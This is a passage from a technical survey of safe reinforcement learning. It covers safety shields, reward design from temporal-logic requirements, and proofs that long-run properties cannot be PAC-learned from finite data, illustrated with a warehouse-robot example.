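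The full version of the paper covers 43 properties and seven agents. Every agent let the gun overheat in *Assault*. Most agents either satisfied a property in all 30 runs or violated it in all 30, which means that many of the failures occurred in every run. Safety and reward were correlated (r = 0.69), but no agent reached even half on the safety measure.

The researchers' remedy was a shield that uses the game emulator before each move to try out possible sequences of actions, up to five steps ahead in the main experiments. It blocks any action that cannot be continued safely for that long and picks the one the agent ranks highest from the rest. If no safe continuation exists, it allows the agent's original choice. With 18 possible actions, the worst case is 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, sequences per move, but the shield usually finds a safe one quickly.

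The shield made all the agents satisfy the properties that need little foresight, without any retraining. It also fixed the remaining failures on some harder properties that an agent had already satisfied in most runs. But for the agent trained with DQN, the original form of deep Q-learning, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run with and without the shield. In *Bowling*, the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins, and the computation needed to look ahead grows exponentially with the number of steps. Five safe steps can also lead to a state with no safe sixth step, so this shield gives no guarantee for an endless run.

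### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent policies still have this gap between score and safety. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) tested six policies for balancing a pole on a cart, all with average returns of at least 490 out of 500. It could not verify any of them as safe for 200 steps, and it could verify one for only 27. The method can wrongly label a safe policy unsafe, but for two of the policies it found actual runs that failed. One of them failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a one in 8,000 chance of revealing the fault. All six policies are decision trees, which are easier to analyse than neural networks, so a policy can have a high average return and still fail in rare cases even without a neural network.

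In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained neural network policies in simulated episodes of at most 300 steps. They then ran the best policy on a physical robot for 500 trials in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. Its success rate fell from 98.3% to 90.0%, and its collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%. They also calculated the share of visited states in which small sensor errors would not lead the policy into an immediate collision. This share was 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% in the laboratory, so a check of single decisions can miss a large rise in collisions over whole runs.

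*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) presents a related benchmark for robots that follow natural-language directions through simulated buildings. It tested six published agents, and between 38.5% and 56.8% of their successful runs included at least one collision, depending on the agent. The agent with the highest success rate also had the highest collision rate among its successful runs. When the simulator stopped agents from sliding along walls, many got stuck repeating the same blocked move, much like the Turtlebots in their loops. The benchmark is not specific to reinforcement learning, and a "collision" only means that the simulator cut a movement short.

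### Is the reward or the training at fault?

A failure comes from the reward if even the policy with the highest expected reward would fail in the same way, as with the fast robot. It comes from imperfect optimisation if avoiding it would increase the expected reward. The two kinds of failure need different fixes, since longer training helps only with the second.

Most of the Turtlebot's faults look like failures of optimisation. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, turning on the spot for ever has a return of −0.1, and a collision has a penalty of 1. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1, in addition to the rewards for getting closer. Looping and crashing are therefore both poor choices under the reward when a clear route exists. However, a network without memory has to react in the same way to identical readings from different rooms, so the best policy it can represent might include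 an occasional loop. The expected reward also does not depend on what a policy would do in states it never reaches.

Many of the Atari failures seem to come from the reward instead. The shielded agents were safer but scored only marginally higher. According to the full version of the Atari paper, this may explain why training had not removed the violations. Some violations do directly lower the score, such as missing every pin in *Bowling*, so an agent that commits them is playing badly.

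Pole balancing is the clearest case because the reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. Any early failure lowers the return, so a badly chosen reward does not explain the failures. But for the policy that fails from 12 starts in 100 million, removing the fault would raise the average return by at most 0.00006 points out of 500, a difference far too small to detect in ordinary training. König and colleagues kept the reward and instead started half of the new training episodes in states that lead to failure. Across a larger set of policies, this raised the average number of verified safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The average return over 500 steps fell from 496 to 423, probably because the new training episodes ended at step 200 and gave the policies no practice beyond it.

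Stricter penalties can produce the opposite fault, where the robot avoids collisions by staying still and so never reaches its goal. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) notes that policies trained under stringent safety constraints typically keep the robot still.

### How often do such faults occur in use?

None of these studies shows how often trained policies fail this way in practice. The Turtlebot search shows that some input causes a fault, but not how likely the fault is. The Atari figures come from 30 starts in an emulator, and the 8% collision rate comes from one laboratory. The measured failure rates range from every run to about one start in eight million, depending on the task and how the researchers chose the starting states. A warehouse would have its own distribution of states, which nobody has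 sampled.

The runs were also short. The Atari games lasted at most five minutes and the pole-balancing episodes at most 500 steps. Only the Turtlebot's loops are failures over unlimited time, and the researchers established those by proof. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) notes that empirical work on deep reinforcement learning in continuing tasks, which have no resets, is still limited.

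## Can the training objective be rewritten so that maximising it meets the requirement?

If a policy can get more reward by breaking a rule, the designer has to change what training maximises. One way is to keep the reward and limit how much harm the policy may cause. Another is to derive the reward from the requirement.

### Limits on expected cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, each step has a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost, usually discounted, at or below a limit d. Suppose entering the stairwell has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. The owner might set d = 0.05 and take this to mean that the robot has at most a 5% chance of ever falling.

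With a discounted cost, the limit does not bound the probability of ever falling. In the earlier choice between fast and slow driving, each fast step carries a 0.001 risk of falling, and γ = 0.99. If the robot randomly chooses at each step, driving fast with probability 0.53, its expected discounted cost is 0.05. Its return is 90.5, and no policy within the limit earns more. But its risk of falling is about 0.0005 at every step, so it eventually falls with probability 1. A tighter limit does not help, because for any limit above zero, at least one optimal policy spreads the permitted risk over the whole run and is certain to fall eventually.

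The limit can even favour the wrong policy. The table includes the earlier example, in which the robot can either stay on a slippery upper floor or go down a wet ramp once and then be safe forever.

| Policy | Expected discounted cost | Probability of ever falling |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive slowly | 0 | 0 |
| Drive fast with probability 0.53 at each step | 0.05 | 1 |
| Stay on the slippery upper floor | 0.091 | 1 |
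| Take the wet ramp once | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A limit of 0.095 allows the robot to stay upstairs, where it is certain to fall, and forbids the ramp, which is safe nine times out of ten.

A discounted limit does provide some protection early in the run. A fall within the first T steps has a discount weight of at least γ^(T−1), so its probability is at most d/γ^(T−1). With d = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the chance of a fall in the first 100 steps is at most 13.5%. By step 300 the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the probability.

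Two kinds of limit avoid the problem. If the cost is undiscounted and the robot can fall only once, the expected total cost equals the probability of ever falling, so d = 0.05 caps that probability at 5%, as the owner intended. But that total depends on the entire run, and an estimate from 500-step episodes misses any fall after step 500. A limit of exactly zero also works, even with discounting, because any chance of a fall raises the expected cost above zero. But this limit requires a policy with no risk of falling, and training has to distinguish that policy from one with a risk of one in a million.

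Constrained learning can still express preferences that a single reward cannot. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider an objective that ranks policies by one return if they fall below a threshold, and by a second return if they meet it. They prove that no single reward based only on the current state and action can reproduce this ranking, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold. Similarly, no penalty for failure singled out the permitted level of risk in the earlier case.

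### Paying the agent for accepting transitions

With a reward derived from a temporal-logic formula, the designer doesn't have to choose a cost limit. In the usual method, as Alur and colleagues describe it, the designer translates the formula into an automaton, combines it with the environment to form the product MDP, and attaches rewards to the product's transitions so that a high return roughly corresponds to satisfying the formula. An ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning can then train the agent. For the robot, the designer might give a reward of 1 for each accepting transition of the two-state automaton from the first section. The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because a program can update the automaton's state as the robot moves.

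*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) uses a deterministic Rabin automaton. This has one or more pairs of state sets, each made up of a "good" set and a "bad" set, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every ω-regular property, including FG *charger*, which a deterministic Büchi automaton cannot express. For FG *charger*, the good set represents being at the charger and the bad set represents being anywhere else.

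The method gives a positive reward in the good set, a negative one in the bad set and zero elsewhere. It trains a separate policy for each pair, then analyses the resulting transitions to see which policies satisfy the formula. Sadigh and colleagues stated a theorem that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, the method will find one, provided γ is close enough to 1 and the negative reward is large enough. They tested the method on a grid world and a simulated traffic network.

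Hahn and colleagues disproved the theorem with two small counterexamples. The first uses a formula with two pairs and is easy to adapt to the warehouse. Suppose the robot must eventually park for good at one of two chargers, A or B, without ever entering the stairwell. From its starting cell, the command "go" takes it to A or B with equal probability. From either charger, "go" takes it back to the start or into the stairwell, also with equal probability. The robot can satisfy the formula with probability 1 by using "go" once and then staying at whichever charger it reaches.

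But each pair of the automaton covers only one charger. Under the reward for A, a robot that arrives at B gains nothing by staying, so the optimal policy is to drive on towards A. The robot reaches A with probability 2/3 and otherwise falls. The same happens under the reward for B with the chargers swapped, so neither trained policy is right.

The second counterexample works with a single pair whose bad set is empty, and with no negative rewards. In a warehouse version, a safe tour passes the charger at every second step. A risky shortcut leads with probability 0.6 to a spot where the robot can charge at every step, and otherwise to the stairwell. With a reward of 1 per accepting transition, the tour has a limit average of 0.5 and the shortcut has 0.6. Maximising the reward therefore selects the shortcut, although the tour satisfies the requirement with probability 1, because the reward depends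 on how often accepting transitions occur and the requirement is only that they never stop. Discounting with γ close to 1 gives the same ranking.

### The repair and its unknown parameter

Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which makes a single guess and is deterministic afterwards. They also let the agent make that guess, as an extra action. In the example with two chargers, the agent can wait until it reaches one before committing to park there, so the designer does not have to choose a charger in advance.

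The other change removes the effect of how frequently the agent takes accepting transitions. Hahn and colleagues add a final state to the product, and each accepting transition sends the agent there with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1. The agent never leaves the final state and earns a reward only there, so it maximises its reward by maximising the probability of reaching that state. A policy that keeps taking accepting transitions has probability ζⁿ of not having reached the final state after n of them. This probability tends to zero as n grows, so the policy reaches the final state with probability 1, whether it takes an accepting transition at every step or every hundredth step. The safe tour now has a value of 1, compared with 0.6 for the shortcut.

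A policy can also reach the final state by luck, during accepting transitions that it takes before settling into a part of the product where there are none. If a is the policy's satisfaction probability and f is the expected number of accepting transitions before it settles, its probability of reaching the final state is between a and

a + (1 − ζ)f.

This error must be smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. Suppose the best policy satisfies the requirement with probability 0.95, the next best with 0.94, and f can be as high as 1,000. For the proof to hold, 1 − ζ must then be below 0.00001. Both the gap and f depend on the transition probabilities, which the designer does not know. As Alur and colleagues point out, practitioners pick a large default value and hope it is large enough.

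If some policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory. Learning can still go wrong, as Hahn and colleagues found in a model where the agent chooses once between two chains of states. The first chain has many accepting transitions but ends where there are none, while the second has none until the end and then has them forever. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. With a small ζ, it could not distinguish the chains, so the learned policy chose between them at random and satisfied the requirement half the time. With a larger ζ, the learned policy always chose the second chain.

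For example, on a chain that has 20 accepting transitions and then none, an agent reaches the final state with probability 0.88 when ζ = 0.9, 0.18 when ζ = 0.99, and 0.002 when ζ = 0.9999. But a ζ very close to 1 makes the reward rare. At 0.9999, an agent takes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it earns anything, so fewer than 1% of 80-step episodes contain any reward. A model checker with full access to each model confirmed that Hahn and colleagues' method found the correct satisfaction probability in all 21 of their test models. The largest environment had 122 states.

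Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, achieve a similar effect with two discount factors. The agent earns 1 − γ₁ in accepting states, where the discount factor is γ₁. It earns nothing elsewhere, where the discount factor γ₂ is closer to 1. If it returns to an accepting state after every k other steps, its return is

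(1 − γ₁)/(1 − γ₁γ₂ᵏ),

which tends to 1 as γ₂ tends to 1, however large k is. With γ₁ = 0.99, γ₂ = 0.99999 and k = 99, it is 0.91. Rewards arrive much more often than with a rare jump to a final state, but Alur and colleagues note the same limitation. The discount factors must be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown probabilities.

### What can a limit-average reward express?

Limit averages avoid discounting, and for simple requirements they can make the objective exactly the probability of meeting the requirement. Alur and colleagues use a reward machine, which is a reward function with finite memory. For F *goal*, a machine with two internal states gives a reward of 0 at each step until the robot reaches the goal and 1 at each step from then on. The limit average of a run is 1 if the robot ever reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability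 of reaching the goal. For G not *stairs*, the machine gives a reward of 1 at each step until the robot enters the stairwell and 0 from then on.

With this safety reward, the designer does not have to choose a threshold or a penalty. In the ramp example, taking the ramp has a value of 0.9 and staying upstairs has a value of 0, which is the correct order. The reward also corrects the ranking in the freight lift example, where discounting favoured a quick route that reached the charger only half the time. Waiting for the lift now has a value of 1, and the quick route has a value of 0.5.

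These machines read only the labels, such as *stairs*, so one machine works in every environment. Alur and colleagues prove that no such machine exists for GF *charger*. A correct machine would have to give a higher average reward to a robot that is always at its charger than to one that never is. Because the machine has finitely many internal states, the difference is at least some fixed ε > 0. A robot can satisfy the requirement by visiting its charger at such long intervals that its average reward is within ε/2 of what a robot receives without charging. A robot that charges at every step then receives at least ε/2 more. If the robot that always charges has a tiny chance of breaking down at the start, its expected reward is still higher, but its probability of satisfying the requirement is below 1, while the other robot's is exactly 1.

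The reward can need memory even in a small deterministic environment that the designer knows completely. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can stay at home, drive to the station, or drive back. Any run that satisfies the requirement eventually stays at home forever. If the reward has no memory, the limit average of such a run is the reward for one step of staying at home, which is the same as for a car that never leaves. A policy that never visits the station is therefore optimal whenever a correct one is. A reward machine that counts the visits (none, one, or more) solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

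### A reward machine for every ω-regular requirement

Alur and colleagues left open whether reward machines could handle all of LTL if they also read the environment's states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that they can, and that they can also handle every other ω-regular requirement. For any finite set of states and actions and any such requirement, it constructs a reward machine for which every policy that maximises limit-average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the requirement. The construction works for all transition probabilities, so it has no unknown parameter like ζ.

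The construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. In a region where the robot can circulate forever and reach the charger, the machine assigns one action to each state. These actions are chosen so that a robot that follows them keeps visiting every state of a suitable loop, including the charger. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the robot follows them, and no reward ever again after a single deviation. Rewarding the robot just for being in the region would not be enough, because it could stay in one part of the region forever without charging.

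With probability 1, a run whose limit average is 1 has settled into such a loop and satisfies the requirement, so a policy's reward is never higher than its satisfaction probability. Any policy can also be changed to follow the prescribed actions once it enters one of these regions, which makes its reward at least as high as the original policy's satisfaction probability. The maximum reward therefore equals the maximum satisfaction probability.

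If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine records those that have occurred and uses them to compute the loops. A robot that has deviated can start earning reward again after it discovers a new transition. Keeping this record makes the machine exponentially large, whereas a machine given the transitions needs no more memory than the automaton. The result does not contradict the impossibility proof for GF *charger*, because this machine reads states and actions as well as labels. However, the reward is specific to one set of states and already contains a plan for what the robot should do once it reaches a good region.

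The same work also gives an algorithm for learning from these rewards by solving a series of discounted problems. Round k uses a discount factor of γ = 1 − 1/k, a permitted error of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The discount factor eventually exceeds the Blackwell threshold, above which every discount-optimal policy also maximises the limit average, and the permitted error eventually becomes too small to allow any suboptimal policy. From then on, every successful round produces an optimal policy. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

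The proof does not show which round that is. In the example of fast and slow driving, the discount factor first exceeds the threshold in round 113 if the risk per fast step is one in a thousand, and after about 111,000 rounds if it is one in a million. Someone who doesn't know the risk cannot tell whether the latest policy is already optimal. No algorithm can fix this with a number of samples set in advance, as the next section explains. The results also assume finitely many states and actions, all fully observable, which excludes most robots with cameras.

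### Which tasks can a memoryless reward express?

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current transition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies which tasks such rewards can express in finite environments with a given discount factor. In one of its several definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and the reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.

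Suppose a robot must either keep left in both aisles of a warehouse or keep right in both. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then left and right are both optimal choices in each aisle. Mixing them is therefore optimal too, so no Markov reward can express the task. Abel and colleagues tested random tasks in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings some tasks could not be expressed this way. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. The algorithm needs the transition probabilities. A task that is expressible in each of two environments may also have no single reward that works in both.

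These results matter less to an owner who wants only one good policy. Skalse and Abate note that any deterministic policy based only on the current state is optimal for some Markov reward. In the aisles, the designer can reward keeping left. But the designer has to know which policy is good before writing such a reward. Skalse and Abate also argue that how a reward ranks imperfect policies matters more than which policy is optimal, since training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum.

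They also prove that, for γ of at least 0.5, a designer cannot reduce the risk of rare disasters by switching to a Markov reward that ranks all possible runs as before but makes the agent more cautious, like an investor who prefers a certain $900,000 to a 50% chance of $2 million. If two Markov rewards rank all runs in the same way, their returns differ only by a constant and a scale factor, so the agent would take the same gambles under either reward.

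Some sensible instructions cannot be expressed in general by either Markov rewards or LTL. An LTL formula describes only what happens, so it cannot express "always be able to return to the charger", which is about what the robot could do. Skalse and Abate show that for any single environment, some Markov reward ranks policies the way such an instruction would, but that no one Markov reward does so in all environments, except in trivial cases.

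According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an LTL formula can only divide deterministic policies in a deterministic environment into those that satisfy it and those that don't. It therefore cannot rank three policies, such as robots that deliver many boxes, few boxes and none. In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023), Hahn, Perez and colleagues address this by combining an ω-regular requirement with a reward. Their agent first maximises the probability of satisfying the requirement, and only then its discounted reward.

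They illustrate this with a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, where a dangling wire blocks the shortest route. The robot can go the long way round or try to fix the wire, which disables it with probability 1/5. An ordinary reward for each completed round favours the repair, because the benefit of the shorter route outweighs the risk. When completing rounds forever became the first priority, Q-learning found the long, safe route. The same ordering would rule out the idle warehouse robot from the first section, since it would rank below one that also makes deliveries.

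### Neural networks for temporal-logic tasks

The proofs above concern finite environments, and the accompanying experiments mostly used tables of values. With a neural network, the designer can give the automaton's state to the policy as an extra input. Recent methods produce a single network that can follow many formulas, including some not used in training.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) translates each new formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and searches it for cycles that contain an accepting state. Each step on the way to such a cycle becomes a pair of conditions, one to achieve and one to avoid. The policy network receives the resulting sequence along with the state of the environment, so it can take later goals into account. The paper warns that agents that consider only one goal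 at a time can be short-sighted. For example, an agent might enter a room that locks behind it and be unable to reach the next goal. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) deliberately takes the simpler approach of considering one goal at a time, and notes that it extends naturally to tasks without an end.

Success rates are often high but fall on harder formulas. In the experiments in *One Subgoal at a Time*, a competing method that struggles with unfamiliar automata succeeded in 90% of runs on one group of finite tasks and 82% on a more complex group. On another two groups, its success rate fell from 94% to 70%. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025), an earlier paper with the same title as the work of Jackermeier and colleagues, reports that its method outperformed two others on most tasks. Neither of the others could consistently satisfy the infinite-horizon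 tasks, and all three methods succeeded less often as the number of objects to avoid increased.

The scores for infinite-horizon tasks come from finite runs, so they measure something weaker than satisfaction of the formula. *One Subgoal at a Time* reports the share of runs that violate the "never" part and, for the remaining runs, the average number of visits to accepting states.

These methods have been hard to compare because researchers tested them in different environments. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, therefore built a common benchmark with 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm environments, some with moving regions or several robots, and compared five methods on it. Its infinite-horizon formulas include requirements to visit several regions infinitely often while always avoiding others, and to eventually stay in one region forever. Guo and colleagues think it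 is not yet well enough understood how well current methods handle unseen formulas and varied environments.

### From the best policy to a trained network

A correct reward changes which policy is best, but it is no evidence that a particular network implements that policy. With the reward machines for ω-regular requirements, a policy whose limit-average reward is within ε of the maximum also has a satisfaction probability within ε of the maximum. Applying this result to a network requires knowing its true limit-average reward, which depends on the whole of an endless run.

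Suppose the warehouse robot is trained with a reward of 1 per step until it enters the stairwell and 0 afterwards, and the trained network still has a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step. The robot is certain to fall eventually, so its true limit average is 0, the worst possible. But there is a 73% chance that it never falls in 640 test episodes of 500 steps each, and its measured average would then be 1, the highest possible.

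## Can a finite amount of training data establish a long-run property?

In the last example, 640 test episodes were too few to expose a one-in-a-million risk reliably. Thirty million steps would almost certainly expose it, but would probably miss a one-in-a-billion risk. Yang and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution. An LTL requirement is PAC-learnable in an unknown environment if and only if it is finite-horizon, meaning that some fixed number of steps always decides it. G not *stairs*, F *charger* and GF *charger* are not finite-horizon. They are not PAC-learnable because the number of samples a PAC algorithm uses must not depend on the transition probabilities.

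### Two buildings that look the same

The proof uses two mirrored environments. In a warehouse version, the robot starts in a lobby with two doors that usually stick. At each step it must push one door, which opens with probability p. If the door doesn't open, nothing changes. One door leads to a charging room and the other to the stairwell, and the robot stays forever in whichever it enters. The charging room is behind the left door in building A and the right door in building B. The buildings are otherwise identical.

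The best policy is to keep pushing the door to the charging room. This succeeds with probability 1 however small p is, because the robot has unlimited time. Pushing only the other door fails with probability 1. The three requirements, to reach a charger, to keep visiting it and to avoid the stairwell, are equivalent here because the robot meets each of them exactly when it goes through the door to the charging room.

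A learner knows which building it is in once it has seen either door open. Until then, its data are equally likely in both buildings. Any policy's success probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1, so a policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 in building A succeeds with probability 0.1 in building B. If the permitted error ε is below one half, no policy is within ε of the best in both buildings. In at least one of the buildings, a learner that has not seen a door open therefore has at most a 50% chance of choosing a policy within ε of the best.

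With N samples, the chance of seeing a door open is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.000001 and N = 100,000, this is about 9.5%, so in one of the buildings the learner chooses a bad policy at least 45% of the time. To reduce its failure probability to δ in both buildings, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

The table shows what this means for δ = 0.1.

| Probability p that a push opens the door | Highest chance of seeing a door open in 100,000 samples | Minimum samples needed |
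|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost 100% | about 1,600 |
| 0.00001 | 63% | about 161,000 |
| 0.000001 | 9.5% | about 1.6 million |
| 0.0000001 | 1.0% | about 16 million |

A PAC algorithm has to fix N without knowing p, and for any N, the algorithm fails if p is small enough. Better exploration would not help, because the proof holds even when the learner can use a simulator to sample any action in any state, in any order.

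### From one requirement to every infinite-horizon formula

Yang and colleagues construct a similar pair of environments for each infinite-horizon formula. They first show that every such formula has a repeating run whose outcome could still change after any number of repetitions. For G not *stairs*, the robot satisfies the formula if it circles the aisles forever, but it could turn into the stairwell after any number of circuits. In the constructed environments, this undecided stretch repeats in the lobby, and the two doors lead to the two outcomes.

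Finite-horizon requirements avoid the problem because an event too rare to show up in a large sample is also unlikely to happen within a fixed number of steps. Suppose the robot only has to stay out of the stairwell for the next 100 steps and p is 0.000001. Even if it always pushes the wrong door, it succeeds with probability 99.99%, so guessing wrong barely lowers its chance of success. To prove that all finite-horizon formulas are learnable, Yang and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula and apply an existing PAC algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps, H. The bound on the number of samples grows with up to the fourth power of H.

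Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety requirements, and noted that a modified proof covers reachability. In their example, the agent can stay in either of two places, one of which carries a tiny risk at each step. If a policy is nearly certain to stay safe forever when the first place is the risky one, it is nearly certain to fail when the second is. The result also rules out PAC algorithms for limit-average rewards in general, because a limit-average reward can express a safety requirement exactly. Alur and colleagues show that some safety requirement is unlearnable, whereas Yang and colleagues prove that every infinite-horizon LTL formula is.

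### Experiments with fifteen learners

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms needed more data when the decisive transition was rarer. They built 15 learners by combining each of five ways of deriving rewards from LTL, including those of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their respective colleagues, with Q-learning and two related algorithms. One task was the two-door problem with the formula "eventually reach the good state". They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability.

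For each value of p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased. The smaller p was, the more samples a learner needed to succeed 90% of the time. The pattern was similar in a grid world with traps, where the agent's attempts to move failed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9.

The learners found good policies at every p the researchers tried, so these experiments don't show that learning such policies is impossible. But the researchers had set p themselves. Someone training a robot in an unfamiliar building would not know p, so they couldn't tell whether 100,000 samples were enough.

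### Why PAC guarantees for discounted reward do not help

PAC algorithms do exist for discounted reward, because rewards far in the future hardly affect the total. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) generalise this in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. They show that an objective is PAC-learnable if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 100, and H = 459 is enough for an error of 1. A learner can then stop every run at step 459 and treat the task as having a fixed length.

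An LTL formula gives each run a value of 1 or 0, so two runs whose values differ by less than 1 have the same value. The condition therefore holds only for finite-horizon formulas.

A guarantee about discounted reward does little to constrain what happens in the lobby. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on entering the charging room, with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.000001. Even the best policy has an expected return of only about 0.0001, because the door usually takes so long to open. The policy of always pushing the wrong door has a return of 0. A PAC algorithm with a permitted error of 0.001 may output either policy, so it can satisfy its guarantee even when the robot is certain to end up in the stairwell.

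Raising γ to 0.9999999 would increase the best return to about 0.91 and make the difference between the doors obvious. But events up to about 30 million steps ahead could then change the return by 0.05 or more, so the learner would have to consider much longer runs. The designer would also need to know p to see that such a high γ was necessary.

The same limitation applies to objectives that approximate LTL. Yang and colleagues prove that the objective of Bozkurt and colleagues, which uses two discount factors, is PAC-learnable for any fixed values of the factors. They prove the same for discounted reward machines and for a variant of LTL whose operators expire after a random time. However, the guarantee carries over to the original formula only for some discount factors, and the designer needs to know the transition probabilities to choose them. The general condition is sufficient for learnability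 but not necessary. Yang and colleagues constructed a learnable objective that does not meet it, but they knew of no other example in the literature.

### Knowing the smallest transition probability

A learner can do better if it knows something about the environment in advance. The simplest useful fact is a lower bound, p_min, on the nonzero transition probabilities.

Data alone can never show that a transition is impossible. If the robot takes an action 10 million times in the same state without falling, its owner can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk of falling is below about 0.0000003 each time. Even a risk this small would make the robot fall eventually if it kept returning to that state and taking the action. But if the owner also knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.000001, they can conclude with the same confidence that the risk is zero. About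 3 million trials would have been enough for that conclusion.

This makes it possible to learn about endless runs from finite data. After n trials of an action, the chance of having missed a possible exit from a region is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. Once the learner has tried every relevant action often enough, it can be confident that the robot will never leave the region. The learner then only has to estimate the probability of reaching a good region. With p_min = 0.000001 and a 1% chance of error for each action, the learner needs about 4.6 million trials of every action in every state of the region.

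A designer who built the simulator and chose its probabilities may know p_min. For a physical robot, there is no obvious way to find it, since the chance of a wheel slipping could be as small as one in a billion.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) replace the known bound with successive guesses of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. From some stage onwards the guess is low enough, and with probability 1 the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies. For a true minimum of 0.000001, the guess first becomes low enough at stage 20, but a user who does not know the minimum cannot tell when the algorithm has reached that stage. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies typically reached their final success probability by the second stage. On one of these, a model of philosophers sharing forks, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the best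 success probability began to converge only around stage 16, long after it had found a good policy.

### The recurrence time

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use a different parameter, which measures how many steps it takes to observe a run's long-run behaviour. Under a fixed policy, a run in a finite environment eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting every state in that set. The ε-recurrence time T is the smallest number of steps within which the run has visited every state of such a set twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the largest value over all deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. In the lobby, with p = 0.000001 and ε = 0.05, T is about 3 million, because the robot needs that many steps to have a 95% chance of getting through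 a door.

The algorithm takes T as input and works on the product of the environment and the automaton. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and treats an action as known in a state after k tries there. It then repeats three steps.

1. It builds a model that uses the observed frequencies for known actions and assumes that any other action is certain to satisfy the requirement.
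2. It computes the best policy in this model. The optimistic assumption makes untested actions attractive, so the policy explores them.
3. It runs the policy for T steps from the start and updates the counts.

It stops when the policy can no longer reach an unknown action within T steps. With a suitable k, the final policy has a satisfaction probability within 6ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. Perez and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the number of steps during which the current policy is more than 9ε below the best is at most

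Õ(|S|³ |A| T³/ε⁴),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The bound is polynomial but can still be large. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid had to visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, T was 19, ε was 0.05 and δ was 0.1. For these values, the formula for k gives about 71 million tries of each action in each state. The program finished in about 40 minutes, and every policy the researchers observed was optimal, although the guarantee was only that the satisfaction probability would be within 0.3 of the best. In a second experiment, far smaller values of k were usually enough. Perez and colleagues conclude that future work could tighten the bounds.

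The user still has to know T, or an upper bound on it, and T depends on the unknown probabilities. Perez and colleagues show how to calculate an upper bound from p_min, but this bound can be very loose. In the grid experiment, where the smallest transition probability is 0.2, their formula gives a bound of about 22 billion steps, while the true value of T is 19.

The algorithm also assumes that the agent can return to the start after a failure. It treats an action as a success until it has tried that action often enough, so it will try even one that leads into the stairwell. This is harmless in a simulator but could destroy a real robot.

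### How much data does each kind of requirement need?

Later work has measured more precisely how much data is needed to learn a recurrence requirement such as GF *charger*. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state. Their method also handles two requirements at once, such as maximising the probability that a robot keeps serving a set of locations while ensuring that it keeps returning to its charger with at least a given probability.

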